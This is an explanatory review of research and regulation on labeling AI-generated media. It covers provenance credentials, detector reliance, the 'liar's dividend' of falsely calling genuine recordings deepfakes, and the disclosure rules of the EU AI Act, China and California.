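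The share of people who wanted the newsletter stayed between 36.5% and 39.3% regardless of the kind of image or the marks. But people who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter than those who thought it was real, even when it was a genuine photograph. They also rated the site as less accurate and less trustworthy.

That gap doesn't prove that suspicion reduces demand, because readers weren't randomly assigned to be suspicious. Those who already distrusted the site may have been quicker to suspect its pictures. Adena and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of suspicion by using only the change in belief that the labels caused. In that analysis, thinking an image was AI-made clearly lowered people's opinion of the site, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether demand fell too.

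If suspicion caused the full 10-point difference, correcting every mistaken judgment of the uncredited photograph would raise sign-ups by nearly 5 points. The agency credit corrected the judgments of about 4 in every 100 readers, which would raise sign-ups by less than half a point. Publishers could therefore gain by convincing readers that their photographs are real, but a line of text achieves little of that gain. Pipeline Mag describes a similar penalty in research by the Nielsen Norman Group, a website design consultancy, in which participants lost trust in real photographs that they suspected were AI.

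### Relying on a detector

People who can't judge an image's origin might ask a detection tool. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, examined who follows such tools' advice. They showed 292 British adults ten images each, half AI-made, for ten seconds apiece. Participants decided whether each image was AI-made and rated their confidence, then saw a commercial detector's verdict and could change their answer.

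Participants had correctly identified 67% of the less realistic AI images but only 54% of the realistic ones. After seeing the verdict, the groups that saw less realistic images changed 34% of their answers, and the groups that saw realistic ones changed 41%. People were more likely to change an answer if they were less confident in it, were younger, or had a favorable view of AI.

The researchers had chosen only images that the detector judged correctly, so every switch to its answer was a correction. Neither this design nor that of the speech experiment, where the label was random, lets people show whether they can tell good advice from bad. The participants who deferred most readily had the least basis for objecting to a mistake, even though the researchers had told everyone that such tools are not fully accurate. In practice, detectors sometimes label genuine photographs as AI-made, so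 the same readiness to defer would turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

### Genuine footage without a credential

The main objection to marking genuine content is that people will start to distrust genuine content without a mark. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, also worries that marks create false confidence in whatever carries them. Feng and colleagues found both reactions in their experiment, where valid credentials raised belief in a false claim and incomplete ones lowered belief in a true one.

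Distrusting a photograph because it lacks a credential is more reasonable when credentials are common. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 photographs are genuine and that no fake has a valid credential. If 5% of the genuine photographs carry one, a photograph without a credential has an 89.5% chance of being genuine, against 90% for photographs in general, so the missing credential is almost no evidence of a fake. If 90% of the genuine photographs carry one, the chance drops to 47%. Distrusting photographs without credentials is then reasonable as a rule, but it means doubting the 90 genuine photographs that still lack one, such as those from old phones. The objection therefore becomes stronger as credentials spread.

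The invented readers from the earlier image example believe 60% of true posts and 40% of false ones. Suppose a credential makes them 20 percentage points more likely to believe a post, and its absence makes them 5 points less likely. That drop is close to what Pennycook and colleagues found for headlines that lacked a "TRUE" stamp when others carried one.

| True posts with a credential | False posts with a credential | True believed | False believed | d′ | c |
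|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 2% | 57.5% | 35.5% | 0.56 | +0.09 |
| 10% | 10% | 57.5% | 37.5% | 0.51 | +0.06 |
| 80% | 10% | 75% | 37.5% | 0.99 | −0.18 |

While credentials are rare, they mostly make readers more skeptical. In the second row, on a feed of 900 true posts and 100 false ones, readers stop believing five true posts for every false post they stop believing. Credentials could be as common on false posts as on true ones if many false posts used genuine photographs with misleading captions. The third row shows that readers then gain no discernment. The last row shows the large benefit that supporters hope for, which requires credentials on most true posts and few false ones. If readers react as assumed here, they believe fewer true posts than before until a fifth of true posts have credentials.

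Young and colleagues acknowledge the risk to genuine media without credentials, and call for research on display and public education to reduce it. Their other recommendations aim mainly to make the marks dependable. They suggest pairing signed records with watermarks and want public checking tools to show only high-confidence results. Weaker evidence would go to forensic investigators or be clearly distinguished. They also want tools to show which part of a picture was edited, so that viewers don't mistake a slightly altered picture for a wholly artificial one, and want platforms to let people download the full record.

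Young and colleagues recommend that cameras and other recording devices use secure hardware to protect the signing process, because an ordinary offline device cannot provide a high-confidence record. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard already lets a signing certificate reflect how secure the device is. Young and colleagues also ask C2PA to fund or lead research on how people interpret the marks and to keep testing the system for weaknesses. They advise lawmakers to raise requirements only as the technology becomes ready.

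Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but much of this advice would limit what the marks can be used to claim. The recommendation to show the originals and the location of edits has the best experimental support, since that kind of detail helped people reject the composites in the study by Feng and colleagues.

If platforms follow the advice to show credentials only when the evidence is strong, each credential will deserve more trust, but fewer genuine photographs will have one. Footage that bystanders record on ordinary phones is the most likely to lack credentials, and it may be the only evidence of an event. Someone embarrassed by such a recording could then cite the missing credential as a reason to call it fake.

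## The liar's dividend: calling real evidence fake

A person caught on video can easily claim that AI made the footage, whether or not it has a credential. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, an article in the *California Law Review*, called the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend. They expected public education about deepfakes to increase this benefit, so their idea is also an objection to warnings.

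### The argument in four steps

1. News reports, campaigns and deepfakes themselves teach people that convincing fakes exist.
2. People who know this trust recordings less, including genuine ones.
3. Someone whom a genuine recording incriminates calls it a deepfake.
4. The audience, already unsure about recordings, finds the denial easier to believe than it would have before, and the person escapes some or all of the blame.

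Chesney and Citron conclude that liars gain more from calling real evidence fake as the public learns more about the danger of deepfakes. They add that people who already favor the accused will welcome the excuse to ignore the evidence.

In signal detection terms, a viewer who believes the denial of a genuine recording makes a miss, and a warning that raises the cut-off c produces more misses. In the invented example, the general warning raised misses from 30% to 45% of true posts. If one of those posts showed a mayor taking a bribe, 15 more readers in every 100 would doubt it before the mayor denied it. The false denial would then raise the cut-off further for that recording.

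A higher c also stops people from believing some fakes, which helps the victims of fakes. But it leads people to reject some true evidence as well, to the benefit of those whom that evidence would expose.

The objection applies only to education that lowers belief in genuine recordings. The invented lesson in checking claims did not lower belief in true posts, so the mayor should gain nothing from it. Belief in a real political clip fell when Ternovski and colleagues put a warning above it, which supports the second step of the argument. The last two steps concern the denial itself.

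### Genuine recordings that people called fake

In the summer of 2023, a leaked recording circulated in Sudan. In it, the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men discussed the country's 2018 revolution and its leading politicians in damaging terms. On 16 July, Ardol posted a joint statement with one of the men, which said that AI had produced the recording. He pointed out that samples of their voices were public and that it was now easy to imitate anyone, even the dead. Investigators found that the recording was authentic.

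Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, sorted 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of him, and only two (1.9%) expressed belief that AI had made the recording. The most common reason, at 35.2% of all those given, was that the recording was too complex for AI. One commenter mentioned the overlapping voices and the sound of a GPS device in the background. This argument was sensible in 2023, but it weakens as voice generators improve. Other commenters called on Ardol to stand by his words or said they had never trusted him.

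Mohamed compares this with an actual deepfake from March 2024, in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to discuss attacking civilians. Among 106 top comments, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it. But only 10.3% of the reasons for distrust mentioned AI, while 37% attacked the Israeli news presenter who had shared the recording. Some commenters thought the recording was genuine and defended what the general seemed to say.

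Commenters rejected both a false denial and an actual fake, often because of who had posted them. If people judge this way, a popular politician's denial could persuade many more people than Ardol's did. The most-liked comments are also a poor sample of the public, since they reflect only people who care enough to write or like comments.

Politicians were calling real evidence fake before deepfakes became convincing. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, give two examples from 2017. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said that images of police violence in Catalonia were fake photographs.

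The claim that a video is fake sometimes comes from opponents of the person on screen, rather than from that person. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) describes an authentic video of Vladimir Putin from March 2022 in which his hand seemed to glitch near a microphone. Supporters of Ukraine called the video a deepfake and Putin a hologram. In Gabon, opponents of the president claimed that a video of him in good health was a deepfake, which helped to set off a failed military coup.

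### Five experiments on denied scandals

Schiff and colleagues were the first to measure the dividend experimentally. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five preregistered experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals in which a former politician, Democratic or Republican, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In three experiments, everyone read about the scandal. In the other two, some participants read a transcript and others watched the clip.

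The researchers then varied the politician's response. Some participants saw no response, and others read an invented denial. In one version, the politician appealed to uncertainty, saying that nobody can know what is real when false information is everywhere. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents. The politician called the story false and misleading when the scandal appeared as text, and a deepfake when it appeared as video. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, vote for and donate to the politician, and to defend him or her against critics.

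The table gives the change in support compared with no response, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that used both text and video.

| Scandal shown as | Form of denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Text | Blaming opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video | Uncertainty | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Video | Blaming opponents | No detectable effect | +0.14 |

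In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. In the 2022 repeat, a false denial lowered the share from 58% to about 49%. Denials worked on the politician's own party, independents and the other party, although blaming opponents worked best on the politician's own party (0.28 standard deviations, against 0.17 in the other party).

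Denials of video mostly failed. In the first experiment they did worse than denials of text, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048 and p = 0.041). Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to disbelieve. They also suggest that a politician who calls a written story false is simply denying it, whereas one who calls a video a deepfake implies that somebody went to the trouble of making it.

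The null results do not rule out a small dividend for video, since the first experiment had roughly 420 people in each video group and could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The one positive result came in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the repeat. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, an article for the Brookings research institute, the three researchers say that false deepfake claims might work better as awareness increases, but two experiments with different samples cannot test this.

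### What the denials changed

If the dividend works as Chesney and Citron describe, people support the politician because they no longer believe the evidence. The experiments only partly confirm this. Three found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In the fifth, the researchers asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words in the report. Without a denial, 44% agreed. After one, 36% or 35% agreed, depending on its form, and more people chose the middle of the scale.

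In signal detection terms, the hit rate fell by eight or nine points, which would match a rise of about 0.2 in the cut-off for believing the report. But every scandal was real, so the data can't give a false-alarm rate, and neither d′ nor c can be calculated. This is a serious gap because innocent politicians also deny things. Readers who give some weight to a denial may be right to do so on average and go wrong only when the politician lies. Schiff and colleagues note that people who truthfully rebut actual deepfakes may not benefit either.

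The third experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with two older responses, an apology and a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. All 2,996 participants read about the scandal as text. The appeal to uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology (p = 0.012). The plain denial earned 0.05 more than the apology and 0.06 less than the appeal to uncertainty (p = 0.167), but both differences could be due to chance.

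The experiment matters for the argument about education because Chesney and Citron say that liars benefit more when people know about fakes. If so, a politician who says "that story is fake, like so much else today" should do clearly better than one who says "I never said that", but the experiment does not establish this. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also work better than they used to, because audiences are already suspicious. An experiment at a single point in time cannot show whether that is true.

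Two further results are more reassuring. Claims of misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, although trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporting was right. In the second experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the gain in support, but that gain was only 0.08 standard deviations and of borderline significance.

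Schiff and colleagues think their set-up may overstate the effect because all the denials followed the scandal within minutes, whereas in ordinary politics a denial may come days later and compete with repeated denials and fact-checks. But they used retired politicians and fairly mild scandals, and the effect might be larger if a party rallied around a sitting leader.

### A deepfake claim that paid

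Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that genuine video was safe from being dismissed as fake and tested this again in early 2024. Their 182 participants were German speakers, mostly students. Each watched a genuine clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, giving a speech with slurred words and long pauses. The researchers asked them to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk.

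Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. They rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7, and the video from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated").

| Rating | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 4.07 | 3.01 |
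| Phelan's video manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Comey's video manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The difference in ratings of leadership ability was about one standard deviation, far larger than anything Schiff and colleagues found. The difference in suspicion of the video was about 0.7 standard deviations. As a rough conversion, if a rating below the midpoint counts as believing that the video is genuine, about 42% of people failed to believe the true recording after the apology, compared with about 68% after the deepfake claim.

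Even people who had read Phelan's apology were, on average, undecided about whether someone had manipulated his video. Slowing down a genuine clip makes a speaker sound drunk, so footage of someone who sounds drunk may be unusually easy to deny.

Grohmann and colleagues then estimated that about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points) came through people's belief that the video was manipulated. The rest must have come from something else, such as the impression that a politician who fights back is stronger than one who admits to drinking. The split is only approximate because the analysis was exploratory and relied on correlations between answers.

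### Why the two results differ

| | Schiff and colleagues (video) | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Audience | Americans judging former American politicians | Germans judging unfamiliar American politicians |
| Scandal | Insensitive or embarrassing remarks | Apparent drunkenness at work |
| Comparison | No response | Apology |
| Outcome | Willingness to support, defend, vote and donate | Perceived leadership ability |
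| Gain from the deepfake claim | None in three tests, 0.14 standard deviations in the fourth | About 1 standard deviation |

The explanation that would most worry supporters of public warnings is that people became more suspicious of video over time. Between the two sets of experiments, image generators and voice cloning became widely available, and news coverage of deepfakes grew. Greater awareness of deepfakes should have made false claims that a real video is fake more effective in 2024. But it would do so by making people think the video is fake, and only about a sixth of the gain in 2024 came that way.

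The comparison group probably explains more. A politician who apologises tells viewers that the video is real and the accusation is true. The gap between the two groups therefore combines any benefit of the deepfake claim with any harm from the apology. The experiment cannot separate the two because it had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Grohmann and colleagues suggest adding one.

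Apologies did not seem especially damaging in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues. Across their studies of written scandals, the uncertainty denial raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and in the experiment that included apologies, it raised support by 0.10 compared with an apology. The kind of scandal may matter, because an apology for an offensive remark can make amends, while an apology for being drunk in parliament confirms the weakness that the leadership questions measure. If so, the comparison group and the outcome would both have enlarged the gap.

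Grohmann and colleagues suggest familiarity as another reason. Participants in the earlier experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to rate information as more accurate when they have encountered it before. A clip that viewers have already accepted as real is harder to deny than a new one, so the 2024 result is the better guide to the first hours after a leak. However, participants in the 2024 study had no stake in the politicians and could not vote for them.

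Most plausibly, a deepfake claim about unfamiliar video can make people unsure whether the video is real, and the gain of a full standard deviation mostly reflects how badly an apology goes in such a case. The size of the gain over silence is unknown.

### Credibility as a probability

The dividend can also be worked out as a question of probability. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a voter who sees a political recording that has passed some check, such as detection software. They define the dividend as the chance that the recording is fake after all, which is the doubt an honest calculation leaves for a liar to exploit:

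doubt = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In this formula, p is the share of recordings the voter thinks are fake, s is the share of fakes the check flags, and f is the share of genuine recordings it flags by mistake. The top of the fraction is the fakes the check misses, and the bottom is all recordings that pass.

Suppose a voter thinks 20% of recordings are fake, and a check flags 80% of fakes and 5% of genuine recordings. Out of 1,000 recordings, 40 of the 200 fakes and 760 of the 800 genuine ones would pass. Since 40 of the 800 passing recordings are fake, the voter would see a 5% chance that any one of them is fake. If the voter thinks half of all recordings are fake, 100 fakes and 475 genuine recordings would pass, and that chance rises to about 17%.

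The full model also includes signed recordings and assumes that nobody can forge a signature. The table uses the same check throughout and shows how much doubt there is about a genuine unsigned recording.

| Share of recordings thought fake | It passes, nobody signs | It passes, 90% of genuine recordings are signed | The check flags it by mistake, nobody signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 10% | 46% |
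| 20% | 5% | 34% | 80% |
| 50% | 17% | 68% | 94% |
| 80% | 46% | 89% | 98% |

The first column depends on how common people believe fakes are, and warnings can change that belief. If 5% of political recordings are fake but alarming news persuades voters that half are, their doubt about a genuine recording rises from 1% to 17%, even though the recording and the check are the same. This example illustrates the first half of Chesney and Citron's argument.

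By the same calculation, the liar's gain should be limited. A recording with a 17% chance of being fake is still far more likely to be real. Voters would have to think that about 83% of all recordings were fake before a genuine one that passed this check would seem more likely fake than real. Unless the check fails, a liar can hope to win over only people who demand something close to certainty. But the check wrongly flags one genuine recording in 20 as AI-generated, and that mistake gives a politician a strong case even when fakes are rare.

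Darapaneni and colleagues count the greater doubt about unsigned recordings as an advantage, because it gives people a reason to sign.

Their model leaves out the denial itself. A denial is evidence of a fake only if people deny fakes more often than they deny genuine recordings. Suppose that everyone who appears in a fake denies it, and that half of those in genuine recordings do. A denial then doubles the odds that the recording is fake, which raises the doubt from 5% to 9.5%, or from 17% to 30%. The more often politicians deny genuine recordings, the less a denial should sway a careful audience. If everyone in a genuine recording denied it too, a denial would carry no information.

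Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes voters revise their beliefs in line with the evidence, and cite research suggesting that most do not. They think the main harm may be that people gain permission to disbelieve what they already wanted to disbelieve. The model also treats the number of fakes as fixed, although campaigns and platforms affect it.

The formula suggests that AI labels and general warnings could have opposite effects. A warning raises the share of recordings that people think are fake, while a label removes a fake from the unlabeled pool and so makes the remaining recordings more credible. If a third of the fakes carried labels, the 17% doubt about an unlabeled genuine recording would fall to about 12%. This implied authenticity effect would make it harder for a politician to disown a genuine, unlabeled clip. The benefit depends on labeling the fakes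 made to deceive. Labeling a genuine recording makes it less credible, as Clark and Lewandowsky found when they put a false warning on a real bribery confession.

### Denials in court

A false denial can help the accused even if it convinces nobody. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, considers the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes and often relies on phone videos and social media posts. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order may say that someone cloned his voice. The judges may eventually reject this, but the objection can still delay the trial and force both sides to pay for experts. His supporters can also repeat the claim outside the courtroom.

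Suggesting that a recording is a deepfake takes one sentence, whereas proving it genuine may require the original file, the device, platform records and laboratory analysis. Evidence from war zones often loses its metadata for innocent reasons before it reaches investigators, and a lawyer can present the loss as a sign of tampering. A hash, a code computed from a file, can show that nobody has changed the file since investigators collected it, but not that the file was genuine when somebody first uploaded it.

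Dashti proposes three stages. The side presenting a recording first gives a basic account of where it came from. The side objecting must then give a concrete reason to suspect that particular recording, beyond the fact that AI can make fakes. The judges order a closer examination only after that, in proportion to the problem. The second stage is delicate because the court's statute forbids placing any burden of proof on the accused, but Dashti argues that the accused would have to explain the objection, not prove it.

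In terms of the probability model, the second stage would have judges move their cut-off only for evidence about the specific video, not because they believe fakes are common. The proposal is untested because the court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection.

### Labels, warnings and denials in one experiment

No published experiment appears to have combined AI labels or deepfake warnings with a false denial. The idea that these measures could contribute to the liar's dividend is therefore an inference from separate findings that some warnings lower belief in real videos and some false denials raise support for the person who makes them.

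In the closest test, Hameleers and Marquart showed 788 Dutch adults an authentic video of Frans Timmermans, then a European commissioner, promoting the European Union's climate plan. Some participants then read an invented fact-check that either called the video a deepfake or said it contained inaccurate claims. Others read a fact-check three days later or none at all.

Two false fact-checks, one calling the video a deepfake and the other calling it inaccurate, reduced its credibility by about the same amount, even though participants found the deepfake claim less believable. The effect was still there after three days. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without a fact-check and 3.78 after the deepfake claim. Support for the climate plan did not change. The loss of credibility was larger among people who thought climate change was urgent,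 so it did not depend on wanting the video to be false.

The size of the effect in the main experiment is a little uncertain, because two groups that had seen the same material up to that point also differed significantly in how credible they found the video. The accusation also came from what looked like a neutral fact-checker, not from a politician with something to hide, so the experiment is closer to a mistaken harm label than to a liar's denial.

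A direct test would need four groups: one that gets only a warning, one that gets only a denial, one that gets both, and one that gets neither. The next table shows the expected results if the effects of the warning and the denial add up. It assumes that 84% of people believe a genuine recording when they get neither, that a warning raises the cut-off for belief by 0.3 standard deviations, and that a false denial raises it by 0.5.

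| | No denial | False denial |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 84% believe the recording | 69% |
| Warning | 76% | 58% |

A denial lowers belief in the recording by 15 points without a warning and by 18 points with one. After a denial, 42% of people doubt the recording if they were warned, compared with 31% if they were not, but most of that difference is the warning's own effect on belief in the recording. The warning makes the denial only about three points more effective. Researchers would need about 29,000 participants to have a reasonable chance of detecting a difference that small, nearly twice as many as Schiff and colleagues had in all five of their experiments. Smaller experiments could detect the dividend only if warnings and denials reinforced each other much more strongly.

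The test should also include fake recordings that a politician truthfully denies. A warning that made people take denials more seriously would help honest politicians as well as lying ones, so only an experiment with both real and fake recordings could show whether people had learned which denials to believe.

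## Laws that require AI disclosure

Platforms chose most of the labels discussed so far and can change or drop them, but some jurisdictions now require disclosure by law. China has required visible labels on many kinds of AI content since January 2023 and added more detailed rules in September 2025. Requirements in the European Union and California followed in August 2026.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

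Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for the companies that build AI systems and for those who use them. Builders must put machine-readable marks into the images, video, audio and text their systems produce. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. DLA Piper (2026) adds that a commitment to make watermark detection work across companies follows on 2 February 2027.

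Readers need a tool to see these marks. The visible labels come from people and organizations that use AI professionally, who must disclose deepfakes and some published text. The law defines a deepfake as any AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, places, objects or events and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or true. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend this to things that could plausibly exist. They exclude depictions of dragons or of elephants driving cars, as well as minor edits such as noise reduction.

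For text, the disclosure duty applies to publications that inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. A publisher is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission expects the review to include at least fact-checking.

Article 50 does not require labels from private individuals who use AI for personal purposes, or from platforms that only host other people's posts. Police may use unlabeled deepfakes where the law authorizes it. Makers of evidently artistic, fictional or satirical works must still disclose deepfakes, but may do so without spoiling the work, for example in the credits. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before 2 August 2026. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

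The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, describes the form of the label. The label's main element is the capital letters "AI", placed where people notice them without clicking, such as the top right corner of a picture. The EU offers free icons that add the word "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED". Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that their own methods meet the law. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission.

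The signatories accept that the label indicates an item's artificial origin and is not meant to indicate its trustworthiness. This makes it an AI label rather than a harm label, although the law applies it mainly to content that could deceive.

### China's labeling measures

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, impose duties on AI services, platforms and users.

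In China, AI services must put a visible label on their output and a hidden one in the file's metadata, with the service's name or code and a reference number. A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, requires the visible label to include "artificial intelligence" or "AI" together with "generation" or "synthesis". On a picture, the words must be at an edge or corner, and their height must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. A video must show them for at least two seconds. Audio can use a short-long-short-short rhythm instead, which is Morse code for "AI".

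Platforms must check each upload's metadata and add a notice of their own. The wording depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata contains the hidden label, the notice states that the content is AI-generated.
- If it doesn't, but the user declares AI use, the notice states that the content might be AI-generated.
- If the platform has only found traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

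Users must declare AI content, but a publisher who declares that a picture is AI-generated can receive a weaker notice than one who leaves the metadata intact and declares nothing.

The "suspected" notice will often be wrong unless platforms use it sparingly. Suppose 1,000 images have no hidden label and no declaration, and 100 of them are AI-made. With its cut-off at the midpoint, the detector from the earlier example, with a d′ of 2, would flag 84 AI images and 144 photographs, so 63% of the notices would be on genuine photographs. With the stricter cut-off, it would flag 37 AI images and 9 photographs, so 80% of the notices would be correct, but it would miss most of the AI images. An official notice of suspicion on genuine footage would also help anyone who wants to dismiss it as fake.

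China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) require visible labels on content from services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public". The list of such services includes chatbots, writing tools, voice synthesis and anything else that generates or significantly alters content, and the national standard adds text-to-image and music tools. The duty to label therefore depends on the type of tool, not on whether a particular item is deceptive, and it covers nearly everything that public AI services produce.

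The measures do not exempt satire, art or editor-checked text. A service can provide a copy without the visible label only if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling it, and the service keeps a log for at least six months.

### California's hidden marks

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* relies less on visible labels. It applies to companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, these companies have had to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The tool recognizes only content from the company's own system. The act does not cover text, and only state authorities can enforce it.

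The California AI Transparency Act makes the visible mark optional, so it will change little for readers until 1 January 2027. Large platforms must then detect the hidden data about a file's origin and give users access to it. They can do this with a link or a copy of the file with the data attached, according to Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law*. Readers who don't look for the data may still see no more than they do now.

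California's law extends to genuine content, while Article 50 and the Chinese measures do not require anyone to mark a genuine photograph. According to LexBlog, amendments signed in October 2025 add duties for makers of capture devices, starting in 2028. Genuine pictures from older cameras will lack the new marks, so California could be the first place to face the problem with credentials at scale.

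### One true story under two laws

Suppose a newspaper publishes an accurate report on a strike by garbage collectors in Paris. It has no photographer available, so it illustrates the report with a realistic AI-generated picture of garbage on a Paris street and posts both on social media.

In the EU, the newspaper must label its picture because it is using AI professionally and the picture counts as a deepfake. The picture shows a real place and could pass as a photograph. The lighter rules for creative works don't apply, because the European Commission excludes news reporting from them and gives priority to the informative side of mixed content. Readers see "AI" on the picture but no label on the text, because an editor's check can exempt an AI-drafted article but not a picture.

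If the newspaper published in China and made the picture with a Chinese image tool, readers would see the words "AI generated" in a corner of the picture and the platform's notice beside the post. The table also shows what they would see if the newspaper changed the picture or the text.

| Post | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| True report, realistic AI picture | "AI" on the picture | Words on the picture and a platform notice |
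| True report, AI-made cartoon | No label | Words on the picture and a platform notice |
| True report drafted by AI and checked by an editor, genuine photograph | No label | A mark on the text, a platform notice, or both |
| False report written by a person, genuine old photograph | No label | No label |

Only the last post would mislead readers about the strike, and neither law would label it. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels lowered belief in true claims beside AI images and raised belief in false claims beside photographs, so both laws could make readers slightly worse at judging these posts. The EU rule would do less harm because it leaves two of the three true posts unlabeled.

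### Labeling deceptive content or all AI content

A disclosure law's effect on discernment depends largely on how it selects content and on whether the notice is about origin or harm.

| Rule | Content with a visible notice | Subject of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, pictures, audio and video | Realistic AI content that could pass as authentic | Origin |
| EU AI Act, text | Public-interest text that nobody has properly reviewed | Origin |
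| Chinese measures | Nearly all output of public AI services | Origin, with a degree of certainty |
| California's act | Whatever users choose to mark | Origin |

None of these laws requires a harm label, even though labels that warn of deception lower belief more than plain AI labels do. Lawmakers have a practical reason not to require one. An image generator can mark a picture as AI-made when it creates it, but the caption is written later, and it takes a fact-checker to establish that a post is false.

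The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating deception itself. It says very large platforms may act against risks to society by, for example, prominently marking generated or manipulated media that falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission notes that this covers fakes made with any tool, not only AI. The measure does not cover a genuine photograph with a false caption, because nobody generated or manipulated the picture.

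Requiring labels based on whether AI content looks deceptively real should help readers, but how much depends on who complies. In the favorable mix from the earlier image example, 10% of true posts and 60% of false posts have AI images. Suppose that readers react to labels as they did in that example, and that only a third of the AI images on true posts look realistic, while all of the AI images on false posts do.

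| AI images that carry a label | True believed | False believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| All | 62.5% | 30% | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| All realistic ones | 64.2% | 30% | 0.89 | +0.08 |
| All on true posts, one in ten on false posts | 62.5% | 43.5% | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Realistic ones on true posts, one in ten on false posts | 64.2% | 43.5% | 0.53 | −0.10 |

Narrowing the rule to realistic images adds about 0.05 to d′ in both cases. Whether people who post falsehoods also label their images has an effect about seven times as large. Fines will persuade newspapers and advertisers to label their images, but they won't persuade anonymous accounts abroad.

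Hidden marks partly make up for uploaders who don't disclose AI use, because the AI tool adds the marks itself. The marks help readers only if platforms turn them into visible notices. China requires platforms to do this, but Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not, and the European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

The EU's text rule exempts AI-written articles that editors have reviewed, so its label tracks accuracy more closely than a label on all AI-written text would. If editors have checked 800 of 1,000 AI-written articles, and 95% of the checked articles and 70% of the others are accurate, a label on all 1,000 would mark articles that are 90% accurate. The EU label would mark only the 200 unchecked articles, three in ten of which contain errors. Altay and Gilardi found that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. Under the EU rule, that assumption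 is roughly correct, and readers' extra suspicion would be better justified. This advantage depends on publishers reviewing their articles as thoroughly as they claim, and the Code does not ask them to document each review.

### Political advertisements

In the EU, a campaign that uses AI to fabricate a rival's speech has to label it. The European Commission's examples of deepfakes include an AI video of someone resembling a politician addressing an audience. A satirical picture of a politician qualifies for the lighter rules only if viewers can plainly see that it is satire. The duty to label falls on whoever decides how to use AI, so a client that leaves those decisions to an advertising agency is not responsible for the label. By that reasoning, a political party could commission an advertisement this way and have no duty to disclose the use of AI.

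A required "AI" label applies equally to a campaign ad that shows an opponent saying things they never said and to one that illustrates an accurate claim about hospital waiting times with a realistic AI scene. If voters hold the label against the candidate who runs the ad, the honest campaign is penalized for disclosing and has a reason to avoid AI altogether. The label may also do little to protect the misrepresented opponent, since Clark and Lewandowsky's much more explicit warning removed only about half of a deepfake's influence.

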